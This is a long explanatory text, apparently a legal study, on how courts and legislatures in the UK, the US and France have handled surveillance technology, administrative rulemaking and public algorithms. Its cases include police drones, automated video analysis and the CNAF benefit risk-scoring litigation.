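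The Human Rights Act 1998 allowed English courts to apply the Convention directly, and they have since used its requirement of clear law well beyond telephone tapping, including in cases about police facial recognition. A claimant in Malone's position no longer has to show a trespass or wait five years for a ruling from a court abroad.

### Police DNA records

The British government went through a similar sequence with DNA. In 2001 the police in South Yorkshire arrested an eleven-year-old boy, known in the case as S, for attempted robbery, and a man named Michael Marper for harassing his partner. A court acquitted the boy, and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper. Both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA samples. The police refused, because Parliament had just changed the law to let them keep samples from people without convictions.

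This time there was a statute, and English judges could apply Article 8 themselves. They ruled for the police at every level, ending with the House of Lords in 2004. In *S and Marper v the United Kingdom*, decided in December 2008, the Strasbourg court unanimously disagreed. It left open whether the statute was precise enough but objected to its breadth, since the police could indefinitely keep material from anyone they suspected of a recordable offence, regardless of the person's age or how minor the offence was.

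Parliament passed the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which normally requires the police to delete the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people who are not convicted, with exceptions for some who were charged with serious offences. The new rules took effect in October 2013, more than twelve years after the two arrests and almost five after the ruling. Until then, police forces kept following their old guidelines. The UK Supreme Court declared those guidelines unlawful in 2011 but left the remedy to Parliament.

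As in Malone, English judges upheld the practice, Strasbourg condemned it, and Parliament wrote the replacement. Unlike in Malone, the English judges in Marper's case had the same principle as Strasbourg but weighed it differently. A clearer statute would not have helped him if it had been just as broad.

### A gas regulator that would catch up in 2043

In the United States, the Natural Gas Act of 1938 required the Federal Power Commission to keep the price of gas sold between states "just and reasonable". For sixteen years the Commission did not regulate independent producers, the companies that drilled for gas and sold it to pipelines. In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Wisconsin* (1954), the Supreme Court held that the Act covered them too, which gave the Commission several thousand more companies to regulate.

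The U.S. Supreme Court's *Permian Basin Area Rate Cases* (1968) recounts that the Commission began with the method regulators normally use for utilities, which was to add up each company's costs, allow a return on its investment, and work out what it could charge. This method suits a business with a guaranteed territory and steady costs, but gas producers had no territory, competed hard with each other, and spent large sums on searches that often found nothing. A producer that had bad luck in its searches could therefore justify a higher price than its neighbour for the same gas.

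By 1960, 3,372 independent producers had 11,091 price schedules and 33,231 supplements on file with the Commission. Some 570 producers were waiting for decisions on 3,278 price increases. The Commission calculated that if it tripled its staff at once, and the new staff were all as competent as the existing staff, it would clear the work in 2043. James Landis, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission who reviewed the regulators for President-elect Kennedy, called the Commission the federal government's "outstanding example" of a breakdown in administration.

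Delay cost customers money because the Commission could suspend a price increase for five months at most. After that, the producer could charge the new price and owed refunds only if the Commission eventually ruled against it. A family could pay too much for gas for years before the Commission decided the case.

Megarry's court had no such queue. It heard and decided Malone's claim within five months, and more judges would not have changed the result. Unlike Megarry, the Commission had a principle to apply, which Congress had supplied, but even a clearer definition of a reasonable price would have left it with thousands of sets of accounts to examine. A court that meets an unfamiliar police technology may be in Megarry's position, while an office that has to correct software errors one claimant at a time is closer to the Commission's.

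### One price for a whole region

In 1960 the Commission announced that it would set maximum prices for whole producing areas. It started with the Permian Basin, an oil and gas region in western Texas and south-eastern New Mexico. The proceeding was still a hearing with witnesses and evidence, but it had 384 parties, 336 of them producers. Hearings ran from October 1961 to September 1963 and filled more than 30,000 pages of transcript. The Commission issued its decision in August 1965.

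The Commission set two price ceilings. In Texas, they were 16.5 cents per thousand cubic feet for gas from gas wells that producers committed to interstate sale after 1 January 1961, and 14.5 cents for most other gas. The higher price was meant to encourage exploration. Gas that companies had already found, or that was produced along with oil, would reach the market anyway, so a higher price for it would only have increased profits. The Commission based both ceilings on costs averaged across many producers, and allowed a 12 per cent return on investment.

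Using averages did not end the disagreement. For new gas, the producers proposed 23.24 cents, while the companies that bought and distributed it calculated 15.39 cents from the same categories of cost. But the parties could now argue this once for the whole region.

The producers argued that each was entitled to a decision on its own costs, noting that the Act referred to "any natural-gas company" in the singular. The Supreme Court rejected this argument on 1 May 1968. It held that an agency may set prices for a group if it has representative evidence, and that some members may do worse than others as long as the price is not arbitrary. The judges also considered the backlog, and were unwilling to read the Act in a way that would leave the Commission unable to carry it out.

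The Commission still considered some individual cases. A producer could ask for relief if a well cost more to run than it earned at the ceiling price, but an unsuccessful search for gas was not sufficient grounds. The Commission also excused small producers from some of the requirements. It barred producers from filing for prices above the ceiling until January 1968. Otherwise, each could have applied for an increase the day after the decision, and the backlog would have returned.

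Regulating by area greatly reduced the work. The Permian Basin and four other proceedings covered about 90 per cent of the gas sales that the Commission regulated. But the process was still slow. The Supreme Court approved the first area prices fourteen years after it had ordered the Commission to regulate producers. In a later round of the southern Louisiana dispute, a lawyer told the Court that the Commission had opened that case in 1961 and decided it in 1968. By 1974 the country was short of gas, and the Court was hearing about the Commission's programme to encourage more drilling. Many economists blamed price ceilings for the shortage. When a regulator sets the wrong price in a general rule, the mistake immediately affects everyone the rule covers.

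### How American agencies choose between cases and rules

The Commission could change its method because American law leaves that choice largely to the agency. The leading case is still *Chenery II*, the 1947 ruling on the company directors who bought preferred stock. They had committed no fraud, but the purchases would have given them more than a tenth of the reorganised company's common stock.

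The Supreme Court had rejected the first order against them because the Securities and Exchange Commission relied on a duty that it wrongly thought the courts imposed on company directors. A judge may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds that the agency gave at the time, even if better ones exist. That rule would cause trouble for an agency that let software make a decision and wrote the explanation after someone sued.

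The Commission then reached the same result from its own experience of reorganisations and the aims of the statute. The directors argued that it could forbid such purchases only by a general rule for the future. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, though it said that an agency, unlike a court, can make rules in advance and should do so as much as possible. It added that an agency may need to decide case by case when it could not reasonably have foreseen a problem, does not yet know enough about the problem to write a rule, or faces a problem that varies too much for any rule to capture. The Court accepted that a new standard can be hard on the first person it is applied to, but said that this harm must be weighed against the harm of allowing the conduct.

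Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawyers have read far too much into this. Only four justices joined the opinion, and Lawson and Postell think making law by deciding cases raises such serious constitutional questions that courts should presume agencies lack the power to do it. Courts have mostly done the opposite. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co* (1974) concerned 25 employees who bought supplies for an aerospace factory in New York State. They had voted 15 to 9 for a union, but the company refused to bargain, saying the buyers were managers, whom the labour statute did not protect.

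The justices agreed with the company that true managers fell outside the statute, and sent the case back for the labour board to decide whether these buyers were managers. The board had treated buyers as managers for years, and a lower court had held that it could change that position only by making a rule. The Supreme Court held that the board could also change it by deciding a case. It reasoned that buyers' duties differed so much between companies that a general standard would probably be of little use, and that the board had good reason to proceed cautiously. The justices added that deciding a case instead of making a rule might be an abuse of discretion in other circumstances, and noted that nobody here faced a fine or damages for having relied on the old position.

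A case-by-case approach made sense for buyers in American industry, even though there were hundreds of thousands of them, many more than there were gas producers. The labour board had to act only when a dispute arose, and the answer depended on what particular buyers did at work. The Federal Power Commission had to deal with every producer's price, and the gas was much the same whoever sold it. The number of people affected is therefore a poor guide on its own. The number who need a decision and how much those decisions differ matter more.

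The labour board's practice of making policy through cases is now being challenged. In a 2023 case involving the cement company Cemex, the board made it easier to order an employer that had broken the law during an election campaign to bargain with a union. It then used the new standard against Brown-Forman after a union lost an election at the company's Woodford Reserve whiskey distillery.

On 6 March 2026, in *Brown-Forman Corp. v. NLRB*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused by two votes to one to enforce that order. The majority agreed that the company had broken the law, but held that an agency may announce a general standard in a case only if the standard grows out of the facts and is needed to settle the dispute. The new standard was unnecessary, as the National Law Review explains, because the board had found that the cement company would have had to bargain under the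 older test anyway. The dissenting judge thought that *Bell Aerospace* allowed the board's approach.

Bloomberg Government's *Court Skepticism Over NLRB Labor Policy Power Set to Spread* (2026) reports that this appears to be the board's first such defeat in nearly sixty years, and that the same reasoning could threaten its tests for who counts as an independent contractor and what employers may put in staff handbooks. The Ninth Circuit reviewed the Cemex decision itself in April and upheld the order under the older test without ruling on the new one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board's Cemex Doctrine Ignored in Ninth Circuit Review* (2026). In June, Brown-Forman was still urging the full Sixth Circuit to let the ruling in its favour stand, according to Campbell's *Biz Defends 6th Circ. Ruling Limiting NLRB Policy Powers* (2026). When a single appeals court rules against the board,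 it usually follows the ruling in that case but keeps its policy elsewhere, because it considers itself responsible for labour policy in the whole country.

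## Police drones and automated video analysis in French courts

In May 2020 a French judge ordered the Paris police to stop watching the streets with drones because no rule authorized it. This differed from the approach of the English judge Sir Robert Megarry, who in 1979 declined to stop telephone tapping because it was not prohibited. The French ruling came sixteen days after two associations filed their claim.

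The challengers used an urgent procedure called the *référé-liberté*. Under article L. 521-2 of the code of administrative justice, a person or association can ask a judge to protect a fundamental freedom. The claimant must show that the matter is urgent and that a public authority's infringement of the freedom is serious and manifestly unlawful. The code gives the judge 48 hours to rule, though rulings often take longer. The judge may order any measure needed to protect the freedom, normally a provisional one, and the loser can appeal to the Conseil d'État.

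The *référé-suspension* is easier to win than the *référé-liberté*, but the judge does not have to rule within 48 hours. A claimant who has filed an ordinary claim against a decision can ask a judge to suspend the decision until the claim is decided, if the matter is urgent and there is serious doubt about whether the decision is lawful.

### Drones over Paris

On 18 March 2020, the day after France's first Covid lockdown began, the Paris police started flying a drone every day to look for gatherings that broke the rules. The press revealed this on 25 April. La Quadrature du Net, an association that campaigns on surveillance and digital rights, and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed an urgent claim on 2 May. The Paris administrative court rejected it on 5 May. The associations appealed, and the Conseil d'État heard the appeal on 15 May.

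The day before the hearing, the police wrote that they flew the drones at 80 to 100 metres, filmed with a wide angle, did not use the zoom and no longer fitted memory cards. An operator in the command room watched the live pictures and decided whether to send officers to disperse a crowd. The judge heard the argument that the drones collected no personal data, since nobody identified the people on screen or kept the pictures.

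In its order of 18 May, the Conseil d'État accepted that such flights did not in themselves seriously infringe anyone's freedom. But the drones had a zoom and could fly lower, and nothing in the equipment stopped officers from using them to identify people. The judge therefore treated the images as personal data. Under the 1978 data law, the state could process such data for policing only if a ministerial order or a decree authorised it, after a published opinion from the CNIL. The police had no such authorisation. Given the risk of misuse, the judge held that filming without it was a serious and manifestly unlawful infringement of privacy.

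The state had to stop using the drones at once. It could start again if it adopted the missing text or fitted the drones with a device that made it impossible to identify anyone. The judge looked at what the drones could do, and so did not have to establish what the police had actually done with them, which would have been very difficult in two weeks.

The police chose the technical solution, software that blurred people in the live video before it reached the command room. They also flew drones over demonstrations. The May order did not cover these flights because it dealt only with monitoring compliance with the health rules. La Quadrature du Net collected photographs and videos of the drones and asked the Paris court to suspend the flights. The court refused on 4 November because the command room saw only blurred pictures.

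The Conseil d'État overturned that decision on 22 December 2020. To blur a person, the system must first film them clearly, send the images to a server and find the parts that could identify them. The judges held that all these steps count as processing personal data, whatever the operator sees. They suspended the use of drones at demonstrations, and this time the police could resume only if a legal text authorised it. It took two rulings, seven months apart, to cover two uses of the same drones by the same police force.

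### Drones after Parliament legislated

In 2021, the Conseil constitutionnel, the separate body that checks statutes against the constitution, struck down Parliament's first attempt to authorise police drones. It accepted a second version in January 2022 but added its own conditions.

Under this law, a prefect may authorise the police or gendarmerie to film from drones for listed purposes, such as preventing assaults in high-risk places or keeping order at a gathering that may turn violent. The prefect must give written reasons, define the area and limit the number of cameras. An authorisation lasts up to three months and can be renewed, but one for a gathering ends when the gathering does. Drones may not record sound, use facial recognition or link their images automatically to other files. The Conseil constitutionnel added that the prefect must first check that less intrusive means are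 unavailable or would put officers in serious danger.

Since then, most urgent claims have been about whether an authorisation respects this law. On 24 May 2023, the Conseil d'État refused to suspend the decree that put the law into effect, but claimants have had some success against individual authorisations. The urgent judge of the Tribunal administratif de Bordeaux suspended a prefect's order for drone flights over several towns from 12 to 14 September 2025, when a political party was holding its annual gathering in Bordeaux (*Surveillance par drones*, 2025).

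On 21 January 2026, the state's representative in Nouméa, the capital of the French Pacific territory of New Caledonia, authorised the use of drones for three months. The association Vigie Liberté filed an urgent challenge, a *référé-liberté*, which the local court rejected on 29 January. The Conseil d'État rejected its appeal on 9 February, 19 days after the order, without a hearing because it considered the appeal plainly unfounded. Riots in May 2024 had destroyed part of the city's camera network, and the local judge had found that violence still broke out several times a day.

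Vigie Liberté also objected that the drones had thermal cameras and could run algorithmic video analysis. The Conseil d'État replied that the order was not unlawful merely because the drones could be used for purposes it did not permit. In May 2020, the drones' capabilities had decided the case, because they showed that the 1978 law applied and the police lacked the legal text it required. Such a text now exists, and the judge assumes that the police will follow it, which nobody can verify in 19 days.

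The new law also allows far more flying than the practice the court had stopped. In 2020 the Paris police flew one drone at a time, for an average of two to three hours a day. The Nouméa order allowed four drones to film at any hour of the day or night, although each could stay up for less than an hour.

### Illegal parking at the school gates of Nice

The city brought the Nice case, and no one had an urgent claim. On 5 April 2023 the CNIL inspected the city's premises and looked at software that analysed images from street cameras. Nineteen months later, on 13 November 2024, the CNIL's president gave the city formal notice to produce a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people filmed, and to ask for the CNIL's opinion. In that opinion, given on 15 May 2025, the CNIL found that current law did not permit one of the programs, which the city called "school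 entrance intrusion zone". On 18 July 2025 the city asked the Conseil d'État to annul this part of the opinion, and it lost on 30 January 2026.

The program examined live images for vehicles parked illegally in front of schools during opening hours and alerted the municipal police when it found one. It did not need to recognise anybody. The internal security code allows public authorities to film the street to protect public buildings and detect traffic offences, so the city could cite a purpose the law already accepted.

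The Conseil d'État held that the code's permission to use cameras does not cover software that systematically analyses what they film in public places. The code does not mention algorithms, and the judges found no other provision that authorised the software.

Nice had also argued that its program was not a "high-risk" system under the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the danger they pose. The judges did not need to decide this. They wrote that even if the program was low-risk, the CNIL could still conclude that national law did not allow it. A town therefore still needs a legal basis in French law, even if its program is low-risk under the AI Act.

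The city's position had some logic, since a municipal officer may watch a screen for badly parked cars, and the software would have done the same. The Conseil d'État did not explain why the two should be treated differently. The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble had explained this a year earlier, in a case about the town of Moirans. It reasoned that automated analysis needs its own safeguards because it can considerably increase the amount and precision of the information an authority extracts from its images.

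In *Labonne*, a 1919 case on driving certificates, the Conseil d'État let the head of state regulate cars without waiting for Parliament. It did not give the mayor of Nice the same freedom with camera software. The certificate restricted drivers who knew about it and could contest its withdrawal, whereas the software analyses everyone who walks past, usually without their noticing.

The ruling's reasoning does not depend on parking or schools, so it applies to any town that relies on the same articles of the code. But the ruling contains no order to switch anything off, because Nice was the claimant and the judges only had to reject its claim. The CNIL has to make towns comply. In *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025), the record of a hearing before the Assemblée nationale's law committee, the CNIL's president reported 628 inspections in two years and close to 18,000 complaints in 2024, and worried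 that she could not meet expectations without more resources. The court decided the Nice case in just over six months, while the CNIL had taken more than two years to get from its inspection to its opinion.

### Briefcam in Moirans and the contract in Marseille

The Moirans case began with a resident whose street was in view of two of the town's cameras. In July 2020 and February 2021 he asked the town for documents about Briefcam, a program for searching recorded video. The documents showed that the town had decided to install it at the end of 2018 and had begun using it in 2019, without publishing any decision. He and La Quadrature du Net sued on 5 August 2021.

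The Briefcam software analysed recordings from 38 cameras. Its users could filter people by sex, height or clothing, and could follow someone from camera to camera by looking for a similar appearance. The town said that facial recognition required a separate licence. CNIL inspectors who visited in November 2023 recorded that the municipal police used the software mainly to deal with dumped rubbish and vandalism, and to read number plates. The gendarmerie also used it, under an agreement with the state.

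On 24 January 2025 the Grenoble court annulled the mayor's decision. The town had not set a purpose for the analysis or limits on the types of data, the area covered or how long the processing could last. It had also made no provision for informing the public. The prefect's permit for the cameras did not cover algorithms. The judges ordered the town to stop using Briefcam immediately, but did not add the daily fine the claimants wanted. By then the town had been using the program for more than five years, including almost three and a half years after the claim was filed.

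The ruling bound only Moirans. La Quadrature du Net's *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful* names Saint-Denis, Reims and Brest as cities that had chosen this type of surveillance, and encourages people there to demand an end to it. It also criticises the CNIL, which had told the court shortly before the hearing that a town could lawfully use Briefcam to answer requests from criminal investigators. The Conseil d'État's reasoning in the Nice case now gives opponents in other towns a stronger argument, but they still have to make it in each town.

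La Quadrature du Net had begun its challenge in Marseille earlier, but it achieved less there. The city had signed a contract for "intelligent" video surveillance with the company SNEF in November 2018. In December 2019, the magazine Télérama reported that the system would start on about fifty cameras, detecting abandoned objects and fights and following demonstrations. The CNIL told the magazine that it had never heard of the project.

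According to La Quadrature du Net's appeal brief, *Requête d'appel*, the group and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme sued on 17 January 2020 to annul the city's decision to set up the system. On 11 March the judge hearing urgent applications refused to suspend it, because the associations' press articles and contract documents did not show a decision separate from the one to sign the contract. On 14 May the court also rejected the main claim. Four days later the Conseil d'État stopped the use of police drones in Paris.

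The association therefore asked the city in the summer of 2020 to terminate the contract. The city did not reply within two months, which counted as a refusal, and the association filed a new claim on 3 December. Someone who asks a French court to end a public contract they are not party to can argue only that a statute requires the authority to end it, that the contract has a defect so serious that the judge would have to raise it even if no one else did, or that continuing the contract is manifestly contrary to the general interest.

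In its judgment of 2 June 2023, the Tribunal administratif de Marseille therefore set aside most of the association's arguments, including the lack of any legal basis. It also found that the contract did not hand police work to a private company, since municipal staff still watched the images and assessed them. The city had paused the project at the design stage in September 2020. The roughly fifty cameras were running as a test, separately from the main network, and the system deleted their images within ten days. The judges held that, even if the planned processing was excessive, continuing the contract at this stage was not manifestly contrary to the general interest.

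La Quadrature du Net appealed, arguing that fifty working cameras showed the city had not suspended the contract at all. It also argued that a contract to buy unlawful surveillance has an unlawful purpose, and that the judges should have raised this themselves. It had filed its first claim almost three and a half years before the judgment, and no judge had yet ruled on whether Marseille was allowed to analyse its street images automatically.

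The Moirans and Marseille cases ended differently largely because of what their contracts covered. Moirans also argued that its opponents should have challenged its contract within two months, but that contract covered cameras and the software to steer them, and did not mention image analysis. The Grenoble judges could therefore treat the use of Briefcam as a separate decision, which opponents could challenge on any ground. Marseille's contract included the analysis, which shielded the city even though it had been more open about its plans. An administrative court in Orléans has since let La Quadrature du Net challenge a city's contract for microphones with AI analysis, according to the association's *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance*.

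La Quadrature du Net was a claimant in both Paris drone cases and in the Moirans, Marseille and Orléans cases. Its *Bilan moral et d'activités 2025* (2026) reports a staff of ten or eleven and a deficit of nearly 50,000 euros for the year, after it lost a long-standing funder. If the association had to cut its legal work, far fewer of these systems would come before a judge.

### The Olympic experiment and its extensions

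Parliament had already authorised such software on a trial basis. A law of 19 May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed algorithms to analyse images from street cameras and drones at large events. The Conseil constitutionnel had approved the bill two days earlier, with reservations about how the authorities must interpret it. The trial was due to end in March 2025.

At the hearing with the CNIL's president, the deputy Julien Rancoule said the official evaluation had found uneven technical performance and sometimes many false alerts, but no breach of constitutional, European or statutory requirements. He supported the technology in principle and wanted it improved, with systematic human checks.

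The government tried to extend the experiment to 2027 through a transport law. In April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill, which left the government free to propose it again in another bill. The government did so in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, where article 35 extended the experiment to 31 December 2027. Left-wing deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment to repeal the experiment, arguing that the government was preparing to make it permanent. The Assemblée nationale adopted the final text of the bill on 3 February 2026, four days after the Nice ruling, and the Sénat adopted it on 5 February.

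The experiment with automated video analysis concerns events, so a town cannot rely on it to monitor parking outside its schools every day. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025*, one deputy complained that towns were already using such tools although the law allowed them only for events like the Olympics.

Deputies are also considering the 2023 law's model for algorithmic cameras in shops. *Amendement n° CL27* (Midy, 2026), which a committee adopted in January 2026, copies much of that law. A decree would list the events that the software may flag, prefects would authorise each use for up to five years, and the operator would have to test the system first and record what staff did about each alert. The Grenoble court had found safeguards of this sort missing in Moirans. A judge can annul a system for lacking them, but can hardly draw up the list of events,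 appoint an evaluation committee or set an end date.

### Where the judge stops

In *Amnesty International France* (11 October 2023), the Conseil d'État explained the limits on what it can order. Several associations had brought a group action over police identity checks that target people because of their appearance or presumed origin. The judges accepted that such checks are illegal and are not isolated cases, but they rejected the action.

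They had asked the court to order a reform of identity checks, including new limits on when officers may carry them out, a written record for each person stopped, and an independent complaints system. The court held that a judge may order an authority to take useful measures to end a breach of the law, but may not decide public policy in its place. The measures requested would have redefined the use of identity checks in policing and probably required legislation. The Conseil d'État's *Le juge et la hiérarchie des normes* (December 2025), the participants' file for a conference, included the ruling in the reading for a session on who makes the rules.

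The consumer association that wanted controls on where doctors set up practice later lost its case because of the same limit. Courts can still issue detailed orders. In May 2026, for example, the court ordered the state to change both the software of the ANEF website for residence permits and the rules behind its certificates. The law already entitled permit applicants to those certificates, but no law entitled people stopped by the police to a written record of the check, so the judges would have had to create that right themselves.

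## French algorithms that score benefit claimants and rank students

In most of the camera cases, French judges asked whether any legal text authorised the software. The CNIL authorised the risk scoring used by the CNAF, the family-benefits fund, on 25 March 2010, so opponents of the score have to argue about how it treats people. They filed their claim in October 2024, and the Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

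### How the score works

Every month the CNAF's software processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million risk scores, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). Local offices also select files for checks independently of the scores, when staff, partner bodies or the computer system detect an inconsistency (CNAF, 2026). In 2021 high scores led to 254,158 checks, equivalent to about 1.9 per cent of households.

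The formula multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a number for each feature of a household, which statisticians call an odds ratio. The odds are the chance that there is an overpayment divided by the chance that there is not. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief that the claimants filed on 30 January 2026, lists many of these multipliers for the current model, which has two formulas. In the first, receiving more than 250 euros a month of the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people on low pay, multiplies the odds by 2.7. Total benefits of between 200 and 1,400 euros a month multiply them by another 1.5.

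Together these two features raise the odds of an overpayment about fourfold. If a household with neither had a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of an overpayment, a household with both would have about an 18 per cent chance. An income of twice the minimum wage halves the odds. People with low, irregular pay have more changes to report, and so more chances to make a mistake.

### Thirteen years before anyone saw the criteria

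The scoring was never secret. The CNIL published its authorisation, and the journal *Informations sociales* carried an article about it in 2013. But a household that received an inspector's visit could not find out what had raised its score. La Quadrature du Net asked for the source code, and the dispute went to the commission that gives opinions on access to official documents. In March 2023 the fund released parts of old versions but refused to disclose the version in use.

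La Quadrature du Net published its analysis on 27 November 2023, and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, explained its own investigation a week later. In *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, the deputy Couturier asked the government what it would do to correct the discrimination and compensate claimants. By then the fund had been scoring households for more than thirteen years. A legal claim followed less than a year after outsiders could see some of the criteria.

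Fifteen organisations, including Amnesty International France and a social workers' association, asked the CNAF's director to abolish the scoring. He did not reply, and his silence counted as a refusal as of 16 September 2024. They challenged that refusal in the Conseil d'État on 15 October (no. 498440), according to a later brief by La Quadrature du Net. By January 2026 ten more bodies had joined, including the trade union confederation CGT.

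### Is a score a decision?

The claimants' first argument relies on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this article to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the result. The claimants say the CNAF's score works in the same way.

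The fund replies that the only possible decision is an employee's decision to open a check, and that inspectors do not see the scores. It also argues that only a formal administrative act can be a decision. This last argument is weak because EU law gives the word its own meaning, under which a credit agency's calculation can be a decision without being an administrative act.

The claimants have better evidence than opponents of government software usually get. The fund admits that inspectors work from lists of the highest scores, sorted by score. According to the minutes of its AI ethics committee's meeting on 4 November 2025, inspectors check almost all the files in the top 1 per cent. In the same minutes, the CNAF (2025) noted a real risk that a court would treat the score as an automated decision even though a person takes part.

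They also argue that if the score has no significant effect on who gets checked, the fund does not need it and has no right to process the data of millions of people to produce it. This does not quite follow, since a score could help inspectors without deciding for them. But that defence is hard to maintain for files that inspectors almost always check.

### Two kinds of discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic that the law protects. In French law, these characteristics include family situation and economic vulnerability, and the claimants point to multipliers in the score that depend on having an older child, a partner without work or a low-income benefit. The fund answers that it needs this information to calculate what each household is owed. The claimants accept that, but say that needing a fact, such as whether someone's partner works,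 to calculate a payment does not justify using it to choose whom to investigate. They weaken their argument a little by listing every multiplier, even one of 1.1 for people who earn around the minimum wage.

Indirect discrimination happens when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. Those bringing the case rely on an October 2025 study by the fund's own statisticians, which compared the 5 per cent of households with the highest scores with all benefit claimants. Single parents, especially women, were over-represented in this top 5 per cent, as were people on the minimum income and households in which the claimant or their partner came from outside the EU. The fund had given the study to its ethics committee, which includes some of those bringing the case.

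In court the fund called its study unreliable. It also wrote that its targeting tends "by construction" to fall more on low-income households than better-off ones, and less on those with no income. Any other method, such as random selection or picking the largest payments, would put pressure on different groups. The CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, had told the ethics committee in June 2025 that benefits depend on what claimants declare, which leaves room for mistakes and fraud, and that fraud harms the people who need the system (CNAF minutes, 2025).

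France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, sent the court an opinion in October 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net, the ombudsman confirmed that the algorithm seriously discriminates and that no legitimate aim justified the over-representation of protected groups.

The over-representation is real, but it does not by itself show that the score adds bias. Inspectors looking for overpayments will find more of them among people with complicated, means-tested benefits, however they choose the files. A better test would compare the high scorers with households that really had been overpaid. If single mothers made up a larger share of the high scorers than of the overpaid households, the score would be adding a bias of its own. The fund, which has to justify its system, holds the data for this comparison.

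Some deputies want to drop this targeting. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale proposed that, when there is no sign of fraud, the fund choose files at random, regardless of income, family situation or benefits.

### A new model in the middle of the case

The claimants sued over a 2018 model, which the fund replaced in January 2026 for a practical reason. The model had learned from the mistakes people made when they filled in their income declarations themselves, but since March 2025 the fund has filled in much of the declaration, using data from employers and other bodies. By April 2026 claimants were approving 96 per cent of these declarations without asking for changes, the CNAF (2026) reported.

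The new model uses one formula for months with pre-filled declarations and another for months without, then combines the two results. According to the October minutes of the CNAF's ethics committee (2025), it was better than its predecessor at finding files with overpayments of at least 600 euros over six months.

On 15 January 2026 the fund published the new model's source code. Five days later it filed a brief in which it still defended keeping the code in use secret and did not mention the publication. This is awkward for the fund, because it had just shown that it could disclose a working model. On 28 January La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 version too. When the claimants filed their brief two days later, they had received no reply and had still not seen the variables of the model they had been suing over for fifteen months.

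Replacing the model did not end the case, because the claimants had challenged the decision to score people at all. But it meant the court might rule only on software no longer in use, so the claimants added a fallback request. Since a 2021 ruling, the Conseil d'État can repeal a rule that was lawful when made but has become unlawful because circumstances changed. The claimants asked it to treat the new model as such a change and to repeal the scoring from 1 January 2026. They could do this only because the fund had published the code and its October study had found the same groups over-represented in both models.

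The Conseil d'État told the parties that written arguments would close at the end of January 2026, and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring. More than two years after the claim, the court has not ruled or commented publicly on whether either model is lawful. If the claimants won, the fund would have to stop scoring households, but the ruling alone would give nothing to those it has already checked.

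It also would not affect other ways of selecting people. On 12 November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a legal claim against agreements that let the police request checks on benefit claimants. It says the police do this several thousand times a year, on mere suspicion. Inspectors can also get information from police files, for instance to find out who owns a car parked outside the home of a woman who says she lives alone.

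### Hadopi and the cost of asking the EU court

The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the CNAF case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would guide courts throughout the Union. A French case about online piracy shows how long a referral can take.

A decree of 5 March 2010 set up the data system for what the French call the graduated response. When rights holders report that someone has used an internet connection to pirate a film or a song, a public authority asks the internet provider who the subscriber is. It sends a warning the first two times and may refer a third case to prosecutors. The authority was called Hadopi until 2022, when a new regulator, Arcom, took over its work. The interim decision *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2021) records that La Quadrature du Net and three other associations filed their claim on 12 August 2019.

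On 5 July 2021 the Conseil d'État asked the EU court how to interpret the directive on privacy in electronic communications. The court answered on 30 April 2024 that providers may keep records of who was using which internet address, even for pursuing minor offences, but must store them separately from other data that could reveal a person's private life. Once the anti-piracy authority has twice linked the same person's name to the works they are accused of pirating, it needs permission from a court or an independent body to do so again, because a list of film titles may reveal things like someone's sexual orientation.

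On 30 April 2026, exactly two years after the EU court's answer, the Conseil d'État ruled that the decree failed both requirements and ordered the government to bring it into line (*Protecting copyright from piracy* (2026) is the court's own summary). The decree was then sixteen years old, and the claim had taken six years and eight months. The case spent less than three of those years at the EU court and nearly four in Paris.

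The judges also wrote temporary rules for Arcom. Until the government adopts a new decree, the regulator may send the first two warnings. For minor offences, it may ask a provider to identify a subscriber only if it knows that the provider has stored the data separately. In September 2026 the four associations sued again because the prime minister had still not repealed the unlawful provisions. Rees (2026) reports in *Hadopi : Matignon attaqué pour n'avoir pas respecté une décision de justice* that this could be expensive for the state. The temporary rules limit the harm because they bind Arcom whether or not the government acts.

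If the CNAF case took the same route, the fund might well have replaced its new model before the answer came. An answer on what counts as a decision would still be useful, but one on that model's multipliers probably would not.

### The duty to disclose

A French law of 2016 requires authorities to tell people, in an explicit notice, when an algorithm has contributed to an individual decision about them. People can then ask for the algorithm's rules and main features. Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision without this notice has been void.

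As a deputy, Forteza asked the health minister in a written question, *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, how the CNAF was applying the duty. The fund's position in court suggests a way around it. If the score is not a decision, and opening a check is only a step towards one, there is arguably no decision to attach a notice to. Another weakness of the duty is that someone who never receives a notice has no reason to complain that it is missing.

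In 2018 Parliament went further and allowed authorities to take many individual decisions by algorithm alone, which the 1978 data law had restricted. The Conseil constitutionnel approved this on 12 June 2018 because of the safeguards. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and must explain its main features on request. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when it reconsiders the case. The software may not use sensitive data, such as a person's health or religion. If the authority cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone.

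The Conseil constitutionnel also limited the use of machine learning. It held that the authority must remain in control of the software and be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the software handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore may not be the only basis for an individual decision.

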